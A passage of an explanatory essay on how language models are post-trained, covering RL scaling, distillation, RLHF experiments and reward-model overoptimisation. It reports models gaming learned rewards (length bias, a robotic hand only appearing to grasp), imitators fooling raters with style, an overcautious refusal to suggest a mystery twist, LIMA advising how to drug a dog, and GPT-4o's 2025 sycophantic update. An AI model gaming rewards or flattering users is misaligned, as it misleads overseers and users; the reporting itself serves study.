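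Khatri and colleagues' longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to data from the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. With a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours and predicted performance up to 45,000. From three repeated runs, they estimated the uncertainty in the ceiling at about 0.02. The ceiling depended on the training recipe. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that did well in short runs did worse in long ones.

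This is an advance, but the forecasts extend only two or three times beyond the data. They also cover only new problems from the same collection as the training problems, and each curve applies to a single model and dataset. The S shape shouldn't count against RL, because a success rate can't exceed 100% and so has to level off under any kind of training, including pretraining.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, checked whether such forecasts also work for other subjects. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL, fitted curves to the first 200 steps and then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing. The forecasts were reliable for maths, the main subject of training, but less reliable for coding and planning. A formula with no ceiling, in which performance rises steadily with the logarithm of computing, fitted the first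 200 steps about as well as the S-curve. After step 200, a run on maths alone stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while a run on maths and code flattened out. So a developer may not be able to tell early in a run whether a ceiling is near.

Ord's estimate of the returns is far more pessimistic. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord concludes from OpenAI's benchmark results for its reasoning models that RL needs 10,000 times more computing to give the same gain as a 100-fold increase in the computing a model uses to answer. *How well does RL scale*, a version of the argument on an online forum, extends the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining, and other researchers estimate that using 1,000 times more computing to answer has a similar effect. Because RL seemed to need twice as many orders of magnitude as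 answering, Ord guesses that it would have to grow a million-fold to match one GPT step.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on RL scaling, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. The estimate of a million is also very sensitive to its inputs. It would drop to about 30,000 if RL needed one and a half times as many orders of magnitude instead of twice as many.

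### What the bits are about

Counting bits ignores differences in how useful they are. In a 1,000-token solution to a geometry problem, many of the 1,440 bits concern choices such as whether to write "so" or "therefore", or which letter to use for a point. The decision to draw the extra line that solves the problem might account for ten of them. Ord concedes that this weakens the argument. His example of information with very little value is the exact wording of a hastily written online comment. A pass/fail reward contains little information, but all of it is about whether the attempt succeeded.

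*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* explains RL's success by arguing that, for someone who only wants the model to solve a certain kind of task, most of what pretraining teaches is noise, and the useful part gets lost in it. The essay notes that RL often produces strong gains within ten steps, which is basically impossible in pretraining, and that SFT on a model's own successful attempts works less well than RL even though it has a target at every token.

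Bansal and colleagues compared SFT and RL more directly on snapshots of their one-billion-parameter model. SFT used a full written solution to each maths problem, while RL used only the final answer. After 10 billion tokens of pretraining, RL scored higher than SFT on grade-school problems with one attempt each. Both ran until they stopped improving, so the comparison doesn't show which needed less compute. With about 23 different solutions per problem, SFT was better than RL at solving a problem at least once in 8 or 32 attempts. The additional text was apparently most useful when it showed other ways to reach the answer.

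The essay calls its theory speculative, and signals of one bit per attempt are less pure than it suggests. A failed attempt of 10,000 tokens may contain only one mistake, and the reward doesn't show where it is. Another possible reason RL outperforms SFT on correct attempts is that RL also uses the incorrect ones.

Even according to the essay, RL needs a base model that is already close to the desired behaviour, because a small number of bits can only make a small change. The middle phase of training, before RL, brings the model closer. Ord's explanation is compatible with this. He suspects that RL gives models depth in the skills developers choose to train, and that its low information rate will result in a lack of breadth.

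### Running out of people to imitate

Imitation also depends on a supply of good text. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They think data quality may matter less for large models, which have more spare capacity. But if pretraining has improved mainly through more and better text, it could stall when there is little left to collect. Repeating a small, carefully chosen dataset dozens of times works worse than using a larger one of lower average quality. Developers already use a lot of synthetic text. Patel and Han did not test how far it can extend the supply, but they have no particular reason to expect a stall.

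Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human writing, however much of it there is, can't contain discoveries that no human has made yet, so a model that goes beyond human knowledge has to learn from its own experience. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a program can check them. It began with about 100,000 proofs that people had written over many years. It then generated 100 million more through RL and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

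Silver and Sutton apply the same objection to rewards based on human judgement. If an expert rates a plan before anyone has tried it, the model can't discover a better plan that the expert underrates. They prefer rewards that measure consequences, such as a student's exam results or the strength of a new material. This criticism applies much more to RLHF than to RLVR.

Their argument is strongest where attempts are easy to make and checks are reliable, as in formal proofs and board games. In teaching, the reward might not arrive until the exam, so the information per hour would be even lower than in Ord's examples. They also wrote in April 2025 that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", which looks premature given Raschka's 2026 case that pretraining still hasn't reached a plateau. Their point about discoveries doesn't depend on that claim. RL can produce new attempts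 for as long as someone pays for the computing and there are problems of suitable difficulty, whereas imitation needs people to write more text.

### A teacher's score for every token

On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used to merge its specialists, compares the student's probability for each token it writes with the teacher's. The reward for a token is

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

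where both probabilities depend on the text so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. On average these rewards are the reverse KL divergence with its sign changed. The teacher can score a whole answer in one pass because it doesn't have to write anything.

*On-Policy Distillation* (Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines, 2025) gives an example in which a small model answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were pure arithmetic. Distillation penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the tokens before it. A pass/fail reward would have treated all those tokens alike.

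Imitation can take much less compute than RL. In the Qwen3 Technical Report, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.0% on a 2024 competition maths exam after SFT on a teacher's answers. RL raised that to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation, used instead of RL, raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, though that figure doesn't include training the teacher.

Thinking Machines also compared distillation with RL using a single base model. They trained it with RL, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher's performance in fewer than 10 steps, where RL had taken 70, and used 50 to 100 times less compute in total. This suggests that most of the compute in RL goes to finding a good strategy by trial and error, and that learning the strategy takes little compute once a model has found it. Distillation skips the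 search, so it can't replace RL when no teacher has the skill yet.

On-policy distillation doesn't work with every teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must have abilities that are new to the student. Jin, Min and colleagues, in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, show that the usual reverse KL reward makes the student's answers less varied and gives unstable signals where the teacher is uncertain. Developers have adopted the method anyway. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models publicly reported to use on-policy distillation or something close to it.

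### Reward during pretraining

RLVR needs problems with checkable answers, and ordinary text can supply them if the problem is to guess the next token. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for guessing correctly. The model reasoned and guessed eight times for each token that wasn't easy to predict. The text came from 4,428 competition maths problems with solutions, and the 14-billion-parameter model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

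The trained model predicted 23.8% of the hardest tokens correctly, compared with 20.4% for the original model predicting directly. After a further round of RLVR on maths problems, it scored 58.3%, compared with 52.7% for the original model after the same RLVR. Dong and colleagues also tried ordinary next-token training on the same text, which lowered the original model's score from 51.2% to 10.7% before RLVR. This comparison is weak because the plain text probably disrupted the reasoning the model had already learned. The method solves the shortage of problems but not the shortage of information, since the model writes a whole chain of reasoning to get at most one bit of information, while standard pretraining gets a more informative target from a single step.

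*RLP* (2025) uses a graded reward instead. The model writes a thought, and the reward is the amount by which the thought improves its prediction of the real next token:

log p(next token | context, thought) − log p(next token | context)

A thought that raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5 gets a reward of 0.92, and one that lowers it gets a negative reward. This method works on any text without a separate checker, and it gives useful feedback even when the model would rarely have guessed the token exactly. Using it in the last phase of pretraining on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen base model raised the average score on eight maths and science benchmarks by 19%.

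Bansal and colleagues kept the usual RLVR reward for their pretraining snapshots. RL compared less well with SFT on competition-level problems than on grade-school ones. A model four times as large, pretrained on the same text, scored higher both before and after RL but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in maths and reasoning to the small model's pretraining made its gain from RL much bigger and brought RL level with SFT. More attempts per problem did not change the final result.

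Bansal and colleagues also combined the two objectives by averaging an SFT update and an RL update at every step. At every snapshot they tested, this method had the best chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts among the methods that used one written solution per problem, including the standard order of SFT followed by RL.

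## What human feedback adds to a pretrained model

Training on human feedback has greatly raised people's ratings of language models' answers, but GPT-4's exam scores hardly changed when OpenAI tested it before and after RLHF. Most of the experiments showing this contrast date from 2020 to 2023, when base models were weaker and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) was not yet widely used. They are still useful because several of them tested the same base model at successive stages of training.

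### Summaries that beat their own training examples

OpenAI tried RLHF on a single task before applying it to general requests. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, which often end with the poster's own summary. They trained some models by SFT to reproduce these summaries, and trained others further with RLHF, using a reward model trained on about 65,000 comparisons by hired labellers.

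The labellers also compared each model's summaries with the ones the posters had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, and those of an SFT model ten times as large 43% of the time. On a seven-point scale, they gave the top score to 45% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, compared with 20% of those from the SFT model of that size and 23% of the posters' own.

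A model that imitated the posters perfectly would win about half of these comparisons. RLHF can exceed that because a labeller only has to recognise a better summary, not write one. Stiennon and colleagues also point to the maximum likelihood loss, which doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym and trains the model to imitate careless summaries as well as good ones. They tested whether likelihood could be used to tell good summaries from bad. For pairs of summaries from the RLHF model, the SFT model's log probability matched the labellers' preference no more than half the time, while the reward model matched it 62% of the time.

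The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, and this explains about a third of the gap between RLHF and SFT at 6.7 billion parameters. With length held constant, labellers still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time. The model's skill also carried over to news articles, where it nearly matched a model trained on news summaries, although it wrote summaries about half as long.

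A bigger problem with the comparison is that the two sets of models learned from different people. The SFT models imitated Reddit users, while the RLHF models learned from trained labellers who spent thousands of hours on the task. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to train an SFT model on an equal amount of careful writing as a control. Better data may therefore explain some of RLHF's advantage.

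### InstructGPT and the price of pleasing raters

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to whatever requests OpenAI's customers submitted. They hired about 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They evaluated the models on prompts from customers whose requests had not appeared in training.

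The best-known result in the InstructGPT paper is that raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 was a base model and often failed to do what people asked, so the result doesn't mean that the smaller model knew more. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. InstructGPT also properly answered a question about a piece of code, which GPT-3 answered in about half of its attempts. The pretrained model often already had the ability, and feedback made it use that ability more reliably.

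Raters preferred full-size InstructGPT to full-size GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73% of the time. The last two figures have margins of error of two to four points, so they don't differ reliably, but the overall ranking placed RLHF above SFT and SFT above prompting. InstructGPT also followed explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs, more often. It made things up 21% of the time in tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

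This evaluation could have favoured InstructGPT because the contractors who judged the answers had also supplied the training data, and because the prompts came from people who were already using early InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues checked both concerns and found that a separate group of labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and that prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results.

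SFT and RLHF took little computing compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), while SFT took 4.9 and RLHF took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure. On requests from OpenAI's customers, these two steps improved the model more than making it a hundred times larger did.

It did come at a cost in ability. After RLHF the models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax. Their remedy was to put next-token prediction back into the objective:

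E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT) + γ · E[log π(text)]

The first two terms are the usual reward and KL penalty, with the SFT model as the starting point. The third is the log-likelihood of ordinary pretraining text, weighted by γ. Adding this third term reduced the drops in performance on every benchmark, and the model surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage. The model still lagged behind GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. The added term hardly changed the raters' preferences.

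Increasing the KL penalty worked less well than adding the pretraining term. It reduced the reward substantially, and two reading-comprehension scores never fully recovered. A possible reason is that the KL penalty only measures how far the model has moved on customers' prompts, while the pretraining term directly preserves performance on text those prompts don't cover.

Preference training also reproduced the raters' habits. InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told labellers to reward modesty about uncertain claims.

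### Exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports a more direct test of ability. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams, on subjects from law school admission to wine, before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, but RLHF made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy.

Scores on individual exams moved a lot in both directions. Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Some of these tests are short, so the average is more reliable than any single score. On the AMC 12, a school maths competition with 25 questions, the rise from 20% to 32% is three more correct answers.

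OpenAI's multiple-choice prompt included worked examples that ended with a letter, which showed the base model what kind of answer to give. This format tests knowledge and short reasoning well, but it removes the difficulty that RLHF fixes, which is getting the model to answer without being shown how. OpenAI didn't compare the models on free-response questions, because its method of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. A model that can produce the right answer but writes another question instead isn't much use to someone who types in a question without examples.

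This result concerns RLHF as OpenAI practised it in 2023. RL with checkable rewards has since raised exam scores substantially, as in the Qwen3 results on competition maths.

### A thousand examples, or three

If ability comes mostly from pretraining, a little post-training might be enough. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model with SFT on 1,000 examples and no RL. Three quarters of the examples came from web forums and the how-to site wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others. Crowd workers compared the resulting model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They rated its answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had been through RLHF.

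Zhou and colleagues explain this with their superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. Two smaller experiments fit this hypothesis. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many examples didn't improve it, but using better and more varied examples did. Adding just 30 sample conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45% to 76%.

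LIMA's headline results slightly overstate its performance because they count ties in its favour. Raters still strictly preferred GPT-4 in 57% of comparisons. All but one of the rival systems had different base models, so the study can't show what RLHF would have added to LLaMA. The exception was a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, and raters tended to prefer LIMA to it. This is evidence that the quality of examples matters more than their number, but it doesn't show whether SFT is better than RLHF, because both models were trained with SFT.

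LIMA also relied on some human feedback. Its Stack Exchange examples were top answers with a score of at least 10, so the votes of thousands of readers had helped select them. Zhou and colleagues report that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could easily lead the model to give a weak answer.

They also found that during SFT, perplexity on held-out answers got worse while the quality of the model's own answers improved. Ouyang and colleagues had already found that their SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, yet raters liked them better after more passes. Pretraining loss is a good guide to a base model's ability, but during SFT the same measure can be misleading.

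In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tried doing without post-training entirely. They first located where a tuned model departs from its base model. The tuned model wrote an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the tuned model's token. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

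They then wrote a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens, with general instructions and three example answers, and put it in front of every request to the base model. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The averages were:

| Base model | Simple template | Three-example prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
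| Mistral, 7 billion | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

So a prompt recovered most of the effect of post-training on the weakest base model and slightly exceeded it on the other two. Post-training also made some responses worse. The tuned Mistral model answered that Facebook had not changed its corporate name, while the base model with the prompt answered correctly. The larger RLHF model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

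These scores don't show that human feedback was unnecessary, because the prompt relied on what earlier feedback had revealed about people's preferences. Lin and colleagues wrote their examples in ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, numbered points and a summary, and they adapted the instructions from the RLHF version of Llama 2. They suggest that ChatGPT's frequent use of lists came from human feedback.

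The token counts can also understate the effect of tuning. Only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three, but that is 10 to 14 tokens in a 200-token answer, and a few tokens can determine everything after them. For example, once the tuned model has written "I cannot", the base model will predict the rest of the refusal. In a calculation, one wrong sign can make the result wrong. Lin and colleagues accept that coding, mathematics and agents may still need training. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier findings implied, and developers have not cut post-training to 1,000 examples.

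### Style that raters mistake for substance

In both studies the judges were crowd workers or chatbots reading whole answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) shows how badly such ratings can mislead. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues ran SFT on answers collected from ChatGPT, using base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of data. About 70 crowd workers compared the resulting models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

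On benchmarks of factual questions, school and professional subjects, and programming, however, the imitators did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model did. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator were asked about two RL algorithms. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitator's was wrong throughout, but both had an overview, a list of differences and a tidy conclusion, so a crowd worker who didn't know the subject had little chance of noticing the errors.

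Imitation can still transfer ability. When Gudibande and colleagues trained models on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of one factual benchmark, scores on that benchmark rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. Broad imitation failed because a modest dataset covered each skill only thinly. The later success of distillation in mathematics fits this explanation, since developers there train on many worked solutions to a narrow range of problems.

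The finding weakens both the evidence from LIMA, whose crowd workers could have missed errors in the same way, and the case for RLHF. If raters can't tell a confident mistake from a correct answer, a reward model trained on their choices can't learn the difference from them, and some of the wins in a 73% win rate could reflect style rather than accuracy. InstructGPT's lower rate of invented content suggests that its gains weren't all stylistic, at least where labellers could check an answer against a supplied text.

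### Whether imitation would have been enough for ChatGPT

In early 2023, researchers argued about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. Paul Christiano, who had worked on both of OpenAI's RLHF papers, thought RLHF didn't matter much commercially at that point because imitation worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues, but he expected RLHF to become more important over time.

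Some critics saw RLHF as the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. They doubted that OpenAI could easily have written example dialogues for supervised training instead. They thought this would have taken much more work and given poorer control over details such as keeping the chatbot away from controversial statements. Others thought the excitement about ChatGPT came mostly from its free and convenient chat window.

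Both sides cited a pair of OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The first had only supervised training, and the second had RL against a reward model. Christiano described the difference in direct comparisons as real but modest. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, because text-davinci-002 had apparently learned to imitate model-written answers that human reviewers had rated highly. OpenAI may also have changed the data between the two models. At best, the comparison is between two uses of human judgement, filtering and RL.

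The published experiments partly support both positions. SFT alone made InstructGPT a better assistant than prompting did, and LIMA could hold a conversation, so a supervised ChatGPT would probably have been usable. But raters preferred the RLHF version of InstructGPT to the SFT version almost three times out of four, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that SFT alone works "nearly as well". A win rate doesn't measure how large each improvement was, though, and small but consistent improvements would produce the same figure.

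The critics' point about control also has some support. LIMA gave safe replies to only 6 of 10 malicious requests. Asked how to drug a neighbour's barking dog unnoticed, it recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Its training data included only 13 safety examples, so a larger supervised set might have prevented this, but someone would have had to write it.

### The same answers as targets or as rewards

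A fairer comparison would give SFT and RL the same examples. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) did this with 100,000 prompts and reference answers from each of two public datasets. In SFT, the model learned to reproduce the reference answer token by token. In RL, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a separate network turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reward was the cosine of the angle between that vector and the reference answer's vector, which is close to 1 when the two texts have similar meanings, even if their wording differs.

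This method is neither RLHF nor RLVR, since nobody compares answers and no program checks them. It does address the complaint that likelihood penalizes a synonym as if it were an error. However, cosine similarity is a crude measure of an answer's quality, since an answer with one wrong date would presumably still score very well.

On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges replies to open-ended requests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 21.0% of comparisons after SFT, 26.3% after RL on the same data, and 30.7% after SFT followed by RL. The order matches InstructGPT's, although this training used no preference data.

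Results on benchmarks of ability were more mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 33.0% before any post-training, 23.1% after SFT on one of the datasets, and between 32.7% and 34.2% after RL. Running RL after SFT recovered less than two of the 9.9 points lost. SFT did better than RL on a standard coding test, raising the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 56.7% to 65.2%, while RL raised it to at most 62.8%.

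RL seems to have left the base model's strengths and weaknesses mostly unchanged, while SFT changed them more. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues used a learning rate 10 to 30 times higher for SFT than for RL, which gave the SFT models more opportunity to drift. RL also needs more computing, and they did not test SFT with an equal amount.

### Preferences from the start of training

All these methods let the model learn from whatever is on the web and correct its behaviour afterwards. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried to bring preferences into pretraining. Simply deleting bad text would be one way, but it also throws away whatever the model could have learned from it. The method that worked best overall, conditional training, keeps the text and labels it:

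1. Split each document into sentences, or into lines if it is code.
2. Score every piece with an automatic reward function.
3. Put a special "good" marker in front of pieces that score above a threshold and a "bad" marker in front of the others.
4. Pretrain on the result with ordinary next-token prediction.
5. When generating text, start with the "good" marker.

The model learns what both kinds of text look like, and the marker indicates which kind to produce. In the Bayesian terms used earlier for RLHF, it learns the distribution of text given that the text is good. It learns this by maximum likelihood, without an RL loop.

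Korbak and colleagues tested this on models with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training text. Software measured the "human preferences" in the paper's title. A classifier estimated how offensive a sentence was, a detector counted personal details such as names and email addresses, and a style checker counted violations of Python's formatting rules. The classifier is a learned reward, much like a reward model, while the style checker is closer to the programs in RLVR.

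The classifier gave text from the ordinarily pretrained model an average probability of 1.4% of being offensive. Conditional training reduced this to 0.11%. The conditionally trained model was about as good as the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, and nearly as good on a set of language-understanding tasks after further training. It was worse at writing working code, and deleting the worst files reduced that ability less than conditional training did.

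To test whether timing mattered, the researchers also switched ordinary models to training with feedback partway through pretraining, using five different methods. Some models switched halfway through, and others for only the last tenth of the data. The best result for personal details was about 1.8 detections per 1,000 characters in the first group and 2.3 in the second, compared with 1.3 when training included feedback from the start. The difference was larger when another language model repeatedly searched for prompts that would bring out personal details. It needed ten rounds to get the conditionally trained model to the level that a model with late feedback reached after one.

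These late-feedback models aren't a good stand-in for RLHF. Their second phase was supervised, because Korbak and colleagues tried RL with a KL penalty and couldn't get competitive results. The comparison also mixes the timing of feedback with its quantity. A model with feedback from the start saw labels on all 3.3 billion tokens, while the others saw them on half or a tenth. Even a tenth is a far larger share than fine-tuning usually gets, so the gap between feedback from the start and normal practice could be wider still. This experiment doesn't show how much of that gap would remain in a model a thousand times larger.

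## Errors in the learned reward and instability in training

RLHF can go wrong even when training runs smoothly, because the reward model predicts human choices imperfectly and the policy learns to give whatever answers score well, including those the reward model overrates. If training continues long enough, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Training is also often unstable, since the classic algorithm has many settings and can fail when they are slightly off. Rewarding answers that pass a check avoids the reward model's errors, but the checks are sometimes wrong too.

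### When a higher score means a worse answer

To find where answers start to get worse, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they trained a policy with RL against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimisation.

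The gold score can also fall as the proxy score rises without any change to the policy, when the proxy is used to choose among sampled answers. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, so the decline is clear only in averages over many prompts.

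For RL, the average gold score closely followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, which is zero at the peak, so there

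log d = α/β − 1

and the reward is βd. The curve is back at zero, no better than the starting model, when log d = α/β. At that point the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, numbers picked only for illustration, the peak is at d = e^1.5 = 4.48:

| KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
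| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

More than half of the possible gain has been achieved by the time the divergence reaches 1, and increasing the divergence from 4 to 20 adds only 0.34. A slightly better proxy, with β lowered to 0.35, would move the peak out to a divergence of 41 and raise its height to 2.24.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxies had a smaller β, while α hardly depended on size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, but making four passes over the same comparisons didn't. A larger policy gained less from RL because it started from a higher score, and its score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

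Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both with a normal distribution. The expected true reward is then a fixed fraction of the proxy score (both measured from their averages):

Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)]

If the noise has half the variance of the true reward, the fraction is 2/3, and an answer that scores 3 points above average is about 2 points better than average. The score exaggerates the gain, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Answers get worse only if the proxy's errors grow as the policy moves away from the kind of text in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and RL will then produce answers far longer than any a rater saw. Gao and colleagues expect that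 errors of this kind cause most of the decline.

### How the curve has held up

The same curve also describes methods with no separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve accurately relates d to win rates judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Overoptimisation therefore still occurs without a separate reward model, presumably because the policy fits the same limited comparisons.

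Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. They proved that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. Comparisons raise the limit very slowly. If p is 1, the logarithm is 7.1 for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

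Aouad and colleagues then ran an experiment like Gao's, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool rather than training a policy. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted. This fitted far better than growth proportional to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy it was hardly distinguishable from growth proportional to log M.

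All three studies used a model in place of human labellers to judge true quality, so the rise and fall is well established only for quality as scored by a model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup also leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

### Errors that come from the raters

Raters often disagree, and optimisation can make a model follow a narrow majority's preference almost every time. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer with a joke to the same answer without one. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the joke a score advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Under the optimal KL-penalised policy with a penalty weight of 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a joke by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. A model that joked in half its answers would now joke in 98% of them, although four raters in ten prefer answers without one. This happens even with an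 accurate reward model, because the training maximises an average over people who want different things.

Inconsistent choices by individual raters do less harm than a preference most raters share, because the inconsistencies average out. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed about a third of their labels, the peak reward still grew in roughly the same way, though the fit was looser. With more comparisons, the reward model only learns the shared preference more precisely.

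A well-known error in learned rewards is a bias toward length, which added to RLHF's lead in the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues. Gao and colleagues mention that they saw policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that correcting for length doesn't reduce overoptimisation and might even make it worse. A policy trained to raise its score can presumably exploit some other feature instead.

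Raters also can't reward correctness they can't check, as the high ratings for models that imitate ChatGPT showed. Gao and colleagues give an early example of a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. This error should matter more as models take on work that few people can assess.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People also tend to like answers that agree with them. This contributed to a failure in ChatGPT in April 2025, when 500 million people were using it each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update to the GPT-4o model, released on 24 and 25 April, made it more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

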